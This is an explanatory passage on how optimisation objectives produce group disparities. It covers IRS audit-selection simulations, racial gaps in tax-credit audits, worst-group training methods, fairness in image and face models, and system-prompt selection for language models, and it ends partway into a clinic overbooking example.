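Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest. Since they knew how much each person in the test set had underreported, they could apply any selection rule to the same returns and see whom it picked and how much underreporting it found. This makes the study a large fixed-data test. In most of their simulations, the IRS audits 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people a year, the average for the period. Even random audits miss some evasion by the highest earners, so the results may understate what auditing them would bring in.

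The random audits showed that the share of people who underreport their tax by more than $200 rises with income, and that the average amount underreported is largest in the top tenth of earners. But the IRS's actual audit rate in 2014 was higher for the lowest earners than for every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

### Two taxpayers, three objectives

An invented example with two taxpayers shows how the three objectives can conflict. One is a warehouse worker who claims a tax credit for low earners, and the other is a self-employed consultant. For simplicity, assume that an audit of an honest return finds nothing.

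| | Warehouse worker | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of underreporting by more than $200 | 90% | 50% |
| Amount underreported, if any | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount | $1,800 | $10,000 |
| Cost of an audit | $25 | $400 |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | $72 | $25 |

Classification puts the worker first because the worker is more likely to have made an error. Regression puts the consultant first because it ranks by the expected amount, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its size. Return on cost puts the worker first again, but for a different reason.

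The last objective makes financial sense if the agency is short of money and there are plenty of similar workers. With $400 it can audit one consultant and expect $10,000, or audit 16 workers and expect $28,800. But choosing the workers puts 16 people through an audit instead of one, and on average 1.6 of them have done nothing wrong. The ranking also depends on how the agency conducts its audits. If it could audit the consultant by mail for $100, the return would rise to $100 per dollar and the consultant would rank first.

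### What happened on real returns

Black and colleagues compared several kinds of model. One was linear discriminant analysis, which scores each return with a weighted sum and resembles the method the IRS has historically used. Another was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. The no-change rate in the table is the share of audits that find no significant underreporting.

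| How the returns are ranked | Who gets most of the audits | Unpaid tax found | No-change rate | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreporting (weighted sum) | High incomes | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Chance of misreporting (random forest) | Lower-middle and middle incomes | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected amount (random forest) | High incomes | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
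| Expected amount per dollar of cost (random forest) | Low incomes | $21.1 billion | 35% | $0.125 billion |

The first three rows all use the same number of audits. That many audits would have found $29.4 billion with perfect knowledge of who owed what. The last row holds spending fixed instead, so its total is not directly comparable.

The second and third rows use the same returns and the same type of model. Predicting the expected amount of misreporting instead of its likelihood more than tripled the tax found and moved the audits towards high incomes. It also raised the share of audited people who had made no significant error from about one in thirty to almost one in four. An agency that cares most about leaving compliant taxpayers alone therefore has a reason to prefer classification.

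The first two rows show that the random forest was much better at the task it had been given, with a no-change rate of 3.5% instead of 12.8%, but it found half as much tax and picked almost nobody from the highest-earning fifth. Black and colleagues suggest this is because misreporting is easier to predict at lower incomes, even though it is more common at higher ones.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 high earners and 500 of 1,000 middle earners misreport, and that the agency can audit 100 people. A simple model that uses only income selects 100 high earners, about 60 of whom misreport. A more flexible model identifies 100 middle earners who share an unusual combination of entries, 97 of whom misreport. It finds no such group among the high earners, so it selects those middle earners for all 100 audits. The no-change rate falls from 40% to 3%. But if each high earner who misreports underreports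 $10,000 of tax and each middle earner who does so underreports $1,500, the tax found falls from $600,000 to about $145,000.

The results also depend on the $200 threshold. With a threshold of $1,000, the random forest selected much the same people, and with $5,000 it concentrated audits even more on people with lower incomes. Only a threshold of $10,000 shifted the audits almost entirely to high earners. Those audits found $10.1 billion, nearly as much as with regression, but the no-change rate rose to 64%.

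Black and colleagues also tried keeping the classifier and adding fairness constraints across income groups. Requiring equal true positive rates cut the tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and requiring equal false positive rates as well cut it to $0.53 billion. The audits still did not satisfy the constraints, because the method equalised error rates over all the model's predictions, whereas the IRS would act only on the top 0.644%. A simpler rule, that no income group may have a lower audit rate than the group below it, reduced the tax found by only $50 million, but the classifier still found less than a third of the tax that regression did.

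These simulations don't establish why the IRS audited so many low earners in 2014. The researchers didn't have the IRS's models, and the weighted-sum model that resembles them assigned most audits to high earners. The cost of audits is a better explanation.

### Return on each dollar of audit cost

The IRS audits many low-income taxpayers by letter but more often sends trained examiners to see wealthier ones. Black and colleagues estimate that an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. They used the same method to estimate the average annual cost of audits at $125 million, gave the simulated agency that budget, and ranked taxpayers by expected return per dollar. Nearly all the audits went to people with low incomes, whether the model used classification or regression, because the differences in cost outweighed the differences in the predictions.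 The pattern was similar to that of the real audits in 2014.

Ranking by return on cost appeared to find twice as much tax as regression for a quarter of the money. The simulation probably overstates the tax found, because it combines the cost of ordinary audits with the results of much more thorough research audits. A letter asking about one tax credit may not uncover everything that a line-by-line check would. Still, the result shows that an agency with little money has a financial incentive to audit the poor. Regression did worse than classification on a small budget, because the people at the top of its list were expensive to audit. When the researchers worked down each list until the $125 million ran out, regression found $2.2 billion and classification found $3.7 billion.

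Part of the difference in cost comes from the IRS's rules, which treat a failure to answer its letter as an admission. An audit can therefore be cheap and count as successful without anyone establishing what the taxpayer owed. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. In up to 75% of these audits, the IRS ruled against the taxpayer because they didn't reply, the letter couldn't be delivered or the reply was insufficient.

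### Estimating the racial gap

The Earned Income Tax Credit is also central to a second study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, using data from mortgage applications and the census. In an invented example where 12% of the population is Black, the odds that a person is Black start at 12 to 88, or 0.136. If the person's surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in that person's neighbourhood, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 3 = 1.23, a probability of 55%. This calculation assumes that name and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

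The researchers then used these probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counts a person with a 55% probability as 55% of a Black taxpayer and 45% of a non-Black one, and compares average audit rates. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same probability. The second method fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probabilities and compares its values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people with high probabilities face more audits whatever their own race, for instance because they live in poorer neighbourhoods. In records of about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter files, which include self-reported race, both conditions appeared to hold, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

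Across 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the lower estimate is an audit rate of 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others. This difference accounts for 70% to 73% of the overall gap in the researchers' main breakdown, and for 32% to 83% in alternative breakdowns. The IRS selects claimants for audit through a largely automated process that doesn't use race. The researchers still found a gap when they compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

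### From overclaimed credits to total tax

Most audits of claimants come from a program called the Dependent Database, which looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. It checks, for example, whether a child lives with the person claiming them. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to test whether this aim caused the gap. They trained two random forests on claimants' returns, one to predict the dollars of overclaimed credits and the other to predict all the tax a person had underreported, from any source. They then simulated auditing the claimants with the highest predictions, selecting 1.45% of claimants to match the actual audit rate. They repeated the simulation using the true amounts instead of the models' predictions.

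| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the real gap. Changing the target to total underreported tax reversed the gap, with Black claimants audited at about a quarter of the rate of others. Both models used regression, and the team found no evidence that the choice between regression and classification caused the racial gap. In this case, the gap therefore depended on the kind of underreporting the model predicted.

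The reversal happens because the two targets direct audits towards different kinds of misreporting. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims children who live elsewhere and receives $6,000 in credits. Another runs a business and hides so much of its income that he appears poor enough for a $3,000 credit and also avoids $15,000 in ordinary tax. A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the first person higher, $6,000 to $3,000, while a model that predicts total underpaid tax ranks the second higher, $18,000 to $6,000. The law caps the credits, but the tax a person can avoid by hiding income has no fixed limit.

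In the random audits, about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent. Elzayn and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they think family structure probably plays a part. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. Other claimants were more likely to have hidden large amounts of business income. About 2% of them were among the 10% of business underreporters who hid the most, compared with 1% of Black claimants.

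Black claimants generally underreported more than others, but this need not raise their audit rate under both targets. The IRS can audit only 1.45% of claimants, so a model that targets total underreported tax selects almost entirely from the very largest cases, and most of those claimants are not Black.

Data problems also contributed to the original gap. The birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when the person claiming the child is Black, which makes some valid claims hard to confirm. Better records would help, but the fourth row of the table shows that even with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the IRS would audit Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others.

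Total tax is not a neutral target either. Choosing audits with perfect knowledge of total tax would give Black claimants an audit rate of 0.74%. The model trained to predict total tax gives them an even lower rate, 0.45%, so its mistakes now favour them. Whether the new disparity is acceptable depends partly on whether people who owe the most should face the most audits.

### The case for auditing credits

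A strong argument for the old objective is that these audits are cheap. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS spends an average of $23.09 auditing a claimant's return without substantial business income and $369.70 auditing one with it. Changing the target would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, so the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to $345. But the average underreporting found would also rise, from $5,952 to $10,164.

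Which objective looks more efficient depends on the measure. Auditing credits finds about $180 per dollar spent, compared with about $29 for auditing total tax. But after subtracting the cost of the audit, auditing credits brings in about $5,900 per audit and auditing total tax about $9,800. Return per dollar makes sense for an agency that can send as many letters as its budget allows, while return per audit suits one that limits the number of people it audits, perhaps because of the burden on them. Elzayn and colleagues expect that, in the short term, auditing total tax would force the IRS to audit fewer claimants, because it has a fixed number of examiners who can handle business accounts.

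The government also has a duty to stop money from going to people who don't qualify. It classes this credit and two others as high-priority programmes prone to improper payments. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the overall improper payment rate for refundable credits, which people can receive even if they owe no tax, rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The high audit rate dates back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement.

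However, Elzayn and colleagues point out that the law on improper payments requires only a minimum number of random research audits. It doesn't specify how many ordinary audits the IRS must carry out, or require it to prioritise overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. The total gap between taxes owed and taxes paid is also far larger than the amount lost to overclaimed credits, at about $440 billion a year by the estimate Black and colleagues use.

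The apparent success of mail audits is also questionable. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS judged its selection system mainly by the no-change rate. This measure counts an audit as successful if the taxpayer doesn't reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it may keep choosing the kinds of people who don't answer letters, even if many of them were entitled to the money they claimed.

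### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner publicly acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives the fullest account of what followed. In 2024 the IRS began using a new scoring model to select which claimants to audit. The division responsible for most of these audits also started 53% fewer in fiscal 2024 than the year before (86,521, down from 183,607) and moved staff to other work.

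If the IRS audits fewer claimants, fewer Black claimants face an audit, but this alone doesn't make the selection more equal. If the IRS halved the 2014 audit rates for claimants, it would audit 1.5% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others. The gap in percentage points would be half as large, but a Black claimant would still be almost three times as likely as another claimant to face an audit.

The IRS also planned two pilot projects that could change who is selected for audit. One uses machine learning in place of the existing rules for checking whether people qualify for credits. The other, which began in August 2024, tests Elzayn and colleagues' finding more directly by selecting claimants whose business expenses look doubtful. The IRS checks those expenses by mail, so this pilot could also show whether such audits need to cost so much. TIGTA expected preliminary results from it in June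 2025, and results from the machine learning pilot about a year after its planned start in fiscal 2025.

TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group, but TIGTA found it unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had also filled in many of the missing parental records, although fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families.

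The IRS also showed signs of changing its objective. When it tested its new scoring model, it used revenue gained as a measure of performance, which reflects the size of an error as well as its presence. GAO recommended wider use of such measures, along with a no-change rate that leaves out people who didn't reply. The IRS accepted all six recommendations, but GAO still listed every one as open after the IRS's updates in January 2025.

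Since then the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for more complex audits. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its headcount has hardly changed since, despite more than 4,000 new hires, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News). In Black and colleagues' simulations, a tight budget makes cheap audits of low earners look attractive.

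The IRS already uses AI to help select audits, but GAO reported in 2026 that it had no process for ensuring that its AI investments served agency-wide goals. It is uncertain whether the racial gap has narrowed. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers and least often on those in the middle.

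## Maximising average accuracy

Average accuracy, the share of correct predictions over all cases, is easiest to raise where cases are simple or numerous. A model trained to maximise it can therefore make many more errors on a group with harder cases than on other groups, even if that group supplies just as much of the data. Something similar happened in the tax simulations, where the more flexible classifier wasted fewer audits because it concentrated on people whose misreporting was easy to predict.

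### The objective as a weighted sum

The usual training objective is an average over everyone in the dataset. With two groups, sorting its terms by group gives:

overall error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B)

A change to the model that helps group A and hurts group B lowers the overall error if group A's gain multiplied by its share of the data is larger than group B's loss multiplied by its share. Training a model to minimise this average error is called empirical risk minimisation, and *RobustDebias* (2026) describes it as the general choice for large language models too. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor pools results from many jobs, when engineers judge a compressed model by its overall accuracy, or when a reward model learns from raters who disagree.

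If a model's capacity is so limited that it has to use one rule for everyone, it may be unable to serve both groups well and have to trade accuracy for one against accuracy for the other. Suppose the extra-care programme has records of 1,000 patients, 500 from each group, and can predict emergency admissions with either of two rules.

| | Group A | Group B | Average accuracy | Worst-group performance |
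|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 60% |
| Rule 2 | 70% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

A team that maximises average accuracy picks rule 1, because switching to rule 2 would add 100 correct predictions in group B but lose 125 in group A. A team that judges each rule by its performance on the group where it does worst (worst-group performance) picks rule 2. The data are already balanced, and adding a million patients in the same proportions would not change either choice. The first team would pick rule 2 only if group B were over-represented, making up more than five ninths of the data.

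Rule 2 isn't obviously the right choice, since it makes 25 more mistakes in total. But a team that compares only the averages chooses between the rules without noticing. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) notes that even a random sample that represents the population accurately can produce a biased model, because an algorithm that optimises overall performance may favour the majority.

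User groups that start out balanced may also not stay that way. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated a service whose model initially served two equally large groups of users about equally well. In each round, users left at a rate that matched the errors they experienced, and the researchers retrained the model on the remaining users and some newcomers. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and the next model fitted that group slightly worse, so more of its members left. In most runs, accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

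The loss function affects how much a small majority matters. Suppose everyone in group A is at position −1, everyone in group B is at position 1, and one number has to describe them all. If group A has 51% of the people, the number that minimises the average distance is −1, which is exactly right for group A and two units off for group B. The number that minimises the average squared distance is −0.02, almost halfway between the groups.

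### Models that can tell the groups apart

If the model could apply rule 1 to group A and rule 2 to group B, it would be right 95% of the time for group A and 80% for group B, and the conflict would disappear. This requires a flexible enough model and inputs that reveal which group a person belongs to. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) calls the second condition subgroup separability. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise patients' groups from medical images. These told men from women almost perfectly in chest X-rays, scoring about 0.98 out of 1, but scored only 0.64 on retinal photographs, where guessing would score 0.5. A model that uses retinal photographs therefore has to apply much the same rule to both sexes.

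Separability lets a model learn a separate rule for each group, which avoids the trade-off between groups but also reproduces any errors in each group's labels. Jones and Glocker took records from 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute and relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models mostly learned the correct rule from the other group. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy. Past costs caused the same labelling problem in the extra-care example.

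### Which errors more data can remove

Limited capacity is only one reason for a group to have a high error rate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Bias here has its statistical meaning.

| Part of the error | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded inputs | Recording more about each person |
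| Bias | How far the model's typical prediction is from that best rule | A more flexible or more suitable model |
| Variance | How much predictions depend on which sample the team happened to train on | More examples |

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions, some of these terms count negatively, because a random fluctuation can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In the example with two rules, rule 1 is wrong for 40% of group B. Rule 2 would be wrong for only 20%, so at least 20 percentage points of rule 1's error are bias, which more data would not remove.

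To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of different sizes and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α · n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.5 for both groups, while δ is 5% for group A and 12% for group B. With 10,000 examples from group A and 100 from group B, the errors are 6% and 22%. Collecting 9,900 more examples from group B lowers its error to 13%, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to 7. The remaining 7 points come from noise and bias, which more data can't reduce.

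Chen and colleagues found both kinds of gap when they used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But they estimated from fitted curves that even unlimited data would leave a difference of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. This may be because the recorded variables explain less about women's pay in these jobs, in which case more detailed job categories might help.

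The team also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. For predictions of book ratings, by contrast, the fitted curves suggested that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

The method is limited because noise and bias are hard to measure separately when there are many inputs. It also takes the recorded labels as correct, so it would not have found the fault in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost.

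### Balanced photographs, unequal results

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing the training data removes gender stereotypes from image labelling. They trained networks to list the objects or name the activities in photographs from two collections, COCO for objects and imSitu for activities. The networks did not have to predict gender. The team then trained a separate program to guess from the labels alone whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. If the labels contained no information about gender, this program would be right about half the time.

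For COCO, the program guessed gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the true labels, partly because some objects, such as plates, appear more often with women. It was right 70.5% of the time from a network's output. Random mistakes alone should make the output reveal less than the true labels, because they blur the pattern. The researchers therefore added random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's output. The program's accuracy then fell to 60.5%, so the network had exaggerated the link between objects and gender by 9.9 points.

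The researchers then removed photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

| | True labels | True labels with random errors | Network's output | Exaggeration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

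Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the true labels but did not reduce the exaggeration. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on things in the photographs that nobody had labelled. Suppose men and women appear equally often in cooking scenes, which often include children. A network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the collection as a whole, the network will then label too many women as cooking.

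Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156, and the networks became less accurate. The smaller sample could explain part of the result, but a partly balanced set of 15,473 photographs produced almost the same exaggeration (9.7 points).

Changing the objective worked better. The researchers added a critic, a program that predicts gender from the network's internal representation of the photograph. They rewarded the network both for labelling objects correctly and for making the critic fail. On the original, unbalanced COCO photographs, this cut the exaggeration from 9.9 points to 4.6. The network's F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly added labels, fell by 1.2 points.

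The experiment above measured stereotyped labels. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) instead compared how well face recognition works for men and women. They trained networks with 29 architectures and various training settings, 355 runs in all, on gender-balanced selections from two collections of faces. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and identifies a person by finding the most similar list. The researchers recorded an error when the closest match was someone else. They also measured how far off the network was by counting the photographs of other people that were closer than the right one. They defined disparity as the difference between the averages of this count for men and women.

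Among reasonably accurate networks, error and disparity were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 for one collection and 0.29 for the other. A team that chooses the most accurate network therefore can't assume that its disparity is small. The most accurate networks had small disparities in VGGFace2, the larger collection, but not in CelebA.

The researchers then searched 729 architectures, together with training settings, for networks with both low error and low disparity. On VGGFace2 the gain was small. The network they found had a disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the best standard architecture, but its error was slightly higher, at 3.66% rather than 3.56%. On CelebA, the networks they found had lower error and lower disparity than every standard network with an error below 10%.

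The architecture also affected whether other remedies worked. One common remedy deliberately mislabels some training examples from the better-served group. It cut the disparity of one of the new CelebA networks from 2.18 to 0.03, but raised another network's disparity from 2.27 to 5.46 and tripled that network's error.

Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures themselves. Their results support the weaker claim that architecture and training settings change the disparity on a given dataset. Equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee that their photographs are equally easy to match, so the data may still contribute to the disparity.

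### Training for the worst-off group

A more direct response is to replace the average in the objective with the largest of the group errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do this with an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw one of its training examples and calculate the model's loss on it.
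3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, making a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.
5. Go back to step 2.

For example, suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, the loss is 0.2 for group A and 1.0 for group B, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. Group B keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer larger than group A's. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

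The researchers tested it on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. The first is to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water. The second is to tell blond from dark hair when few of the blond people are men. The third is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other when contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest groups are those where the shortcut fails, such as the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

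| Training method | Birds | Hair colour | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 82.8% / 66.4% |
| Average error, groups sampled equally | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 81.2% / 64.8% |
| Worst-group error | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

The second row shows the effect of balancing the groups without changing the objective. Balancing is nearly enough for the two image tasks, where scarcity was a large part of the problem. On the sentence task, it does slightly worse than ordinary training, while worst-group training improves the result by 11 points.

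One reason is that there may be no fixed set of weights that leads to the best rule for the worst-off group. Suppose the earlier example had a rule 3 that is right for 75% of group A and 74% of group B. It would have the best worst-group accuracy of the three, but it never has the highest weighted average. Rule 1 has the highest when group A has more than four ninths of the weight, and rule 2 does when group A has less. At exactly four ninths, both score 75.6% and rule 3 scores 74.4%. Adjusting the weights during training can help, but Sagawa and colleagues' proof that their algorithm finds the best solution covers only convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

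### Small groups, missing labels and lost accuracy

At first the algorithm barely helped on two of the three tasks. A large network can memorise its training examples, which brings every group's training error close to zero and leaves the algorithm no high-error group to weight more heavily. On hair colour, ordinary and worst-group training both reached almost 100% accuracy for every group on the training data, but 41.1% for the worst group on the test data.

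The solution was to stop the network from memorising, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. Early stopping raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour to 88.3% under the worst-group objective, but lowered it to 25.0% under the ordinary one. Hooker's warning that early stopping harms rare examples therefore applies to training that optimises the average, but stopping early can help those examples when the objective protects the worst-off group.

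Because small groups remained easier to overfit, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This makes training concentrate more on small groups. On the bird images, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

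Another objection is that the algorithm needs to know which group each example belongs to. It needs this only in training, so a finished model can work without asking anyone's race or sex, but many organisations don't have the information even for training. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the need for labels by concentrating on the examples with the highest losses, whoever they come from. Their method ignores every example with a loss below a threshold η and, for the rest, minimises the average of:

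(loss − η)²

The designers have to assume only a minimum size for the smallest group. The method then minimises an upper limit on the average loss of any group at least that large. In the simulation with two groups of users, it kept accuracy stable at about 80%.

The team also tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. They recruited 1,000 participants to copy tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, and used their answers to simulate what would happen as users left. The method raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English group.

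Without group labels, however, nobody can be sure whom the method is helping. The examples with the highest losses may be people from a neglected group, or they may be typing errors and wrongly labelled records. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups that need protection may not be the ones it finds.

A third objection is that fairness methods can level down, meaning they narrow a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Jones and Glocker cite evidence of this, and add that ordinary training often beats new fairness methods in more thorough comparisons. A worst-group objective at least doesn't reward levelling down, because a rule that performs worse than another for every group also has lower worst-group performance.

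Minimising the worst-off group's error can still impose large losses for small gains. A team that follows this aim strictly would accept a fall in accuracy from 95% to 70% for group A to raise group B from 60% to 61%. This is more likely when group B's outcomes are hard to predict from anything in the records, because its error stays the highest whatever the model does, and training keeps giving it priority over groups that could benefit more. Recording better information about group B would then make more sense. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their aim to John Rawls's principle that a just society does the most for its worst-off members, and acknowledge that critics find the principle too averse to risk. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy fell modestly, by between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

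### Results on recent language models

Weighting all training examples equally isn't always best, even for overall performance. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the language model Qwen3 to solve mathematical problems. They repeatedly grouped the problems by how often the model currently solved them, rather than by labels, and gave more weight to groups on which it was doing badly. The share of test problems that the models solved in at least one of eight attempts was on average 10.6% higher than with standard training. Because the groups consisted of problems, the result is little evidence about gaps between people.

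For people who use a finished model, it's often easier to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, wrote medical and financial questions in 24 ways, varying features such as language and how much the person seemed to know about the subject. Answers tended to be less complete when the wording suggested low health or financial literacy. The researchers tested 55 system prompts on each of five models and had another language model score the answers, with lower scores being better.

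They chose a mixture of prompts to use in fixed proportions instead of a single prompt. The two-rule example shows why this can help. If the programme applies rule 1 to a random two ninths of patients and rule 2 to the rest, it is right for about 75.6% of each group. This is higher than the accuracy for the worst-off group under either rule alone, although each patient's rule is then chosen at random.

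The best mixture lowered the worst score by 13.7% on average compared with using no prompt. Using a single good prompt achieved most of this improvement. Averaged over the five models and two subjects, the worst score was 2.50 with no prompt, 2.20 with the prompt with the best average, and 2.17 with the mixture. Compared with the best-average prompt, the mixture worsened slightly more individual scores than it improved, but the improvements were larger, so overall quality hardly changed.

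Differences this small could be due to chance, although Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in the worst quarter of scores on questions they had not used to choose the prompts. Marchenko and Somov (2026) show in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* that a reported gain for the worst group can easily mislead. They compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments that mention different identities, and the best prompt improved worst-group performance by 1.9 points. But even if none of the prompts were any better, reporting the best of 36 would show a gain of 2.7 points on average.

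Worst-group performance can also hide progress. In a test of toxic comments in six languages, one prompt improved performance on Amharic, originally the worst-performing language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the reported worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend also tracking the group that was worst at the start.

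Four prompts produced significant gains on Gemma 3 12B for the group with the worst initial performance. None of the prompts reproduced these gains on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two made performance for that group significantly worse on at least one of those models. A team that changes its model therefore has to retest whether its prompt helps the group it is meant to protect.

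## Optimising for speed and cost

Many objectives measure time or money. A clinic wants its doctors to have few idle minutes, an advertiser wants cheap clicks, and a company that runs a language model wants each answer to use little computing power. These objectives don't mention any group, but they can produce disparities if some groups take more time or money to serve than others. This is why ranking tax audits by revenue relative to cost led to most audits falling on low earners, whose tax returns are cheap to check.

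### Double-booking patients who may not come

Doctors sit idle when patients miss appointments, so clinics often give one slot to two patients in the expectation that someone will stay away. Predictive overbooking chooses those patients in two steps. A machine-learning model first predicts each patient's chance of attending, from information such as past absences, the day of the week, employment status and postcode. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best arrangement, then fits everyone into the timetable at the lowest schedule cost:

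schedule cost = a · waiting time + b · idle time + c · overtime

The weights a, b and c reflect how much the clinic minds a minute of each.

In an invented example, a morning has four half-hour slots and five patients. Two patients have a 90% chance of attending and three have a 60% chance. Everyone who comes is on time and needs the full half-hour.

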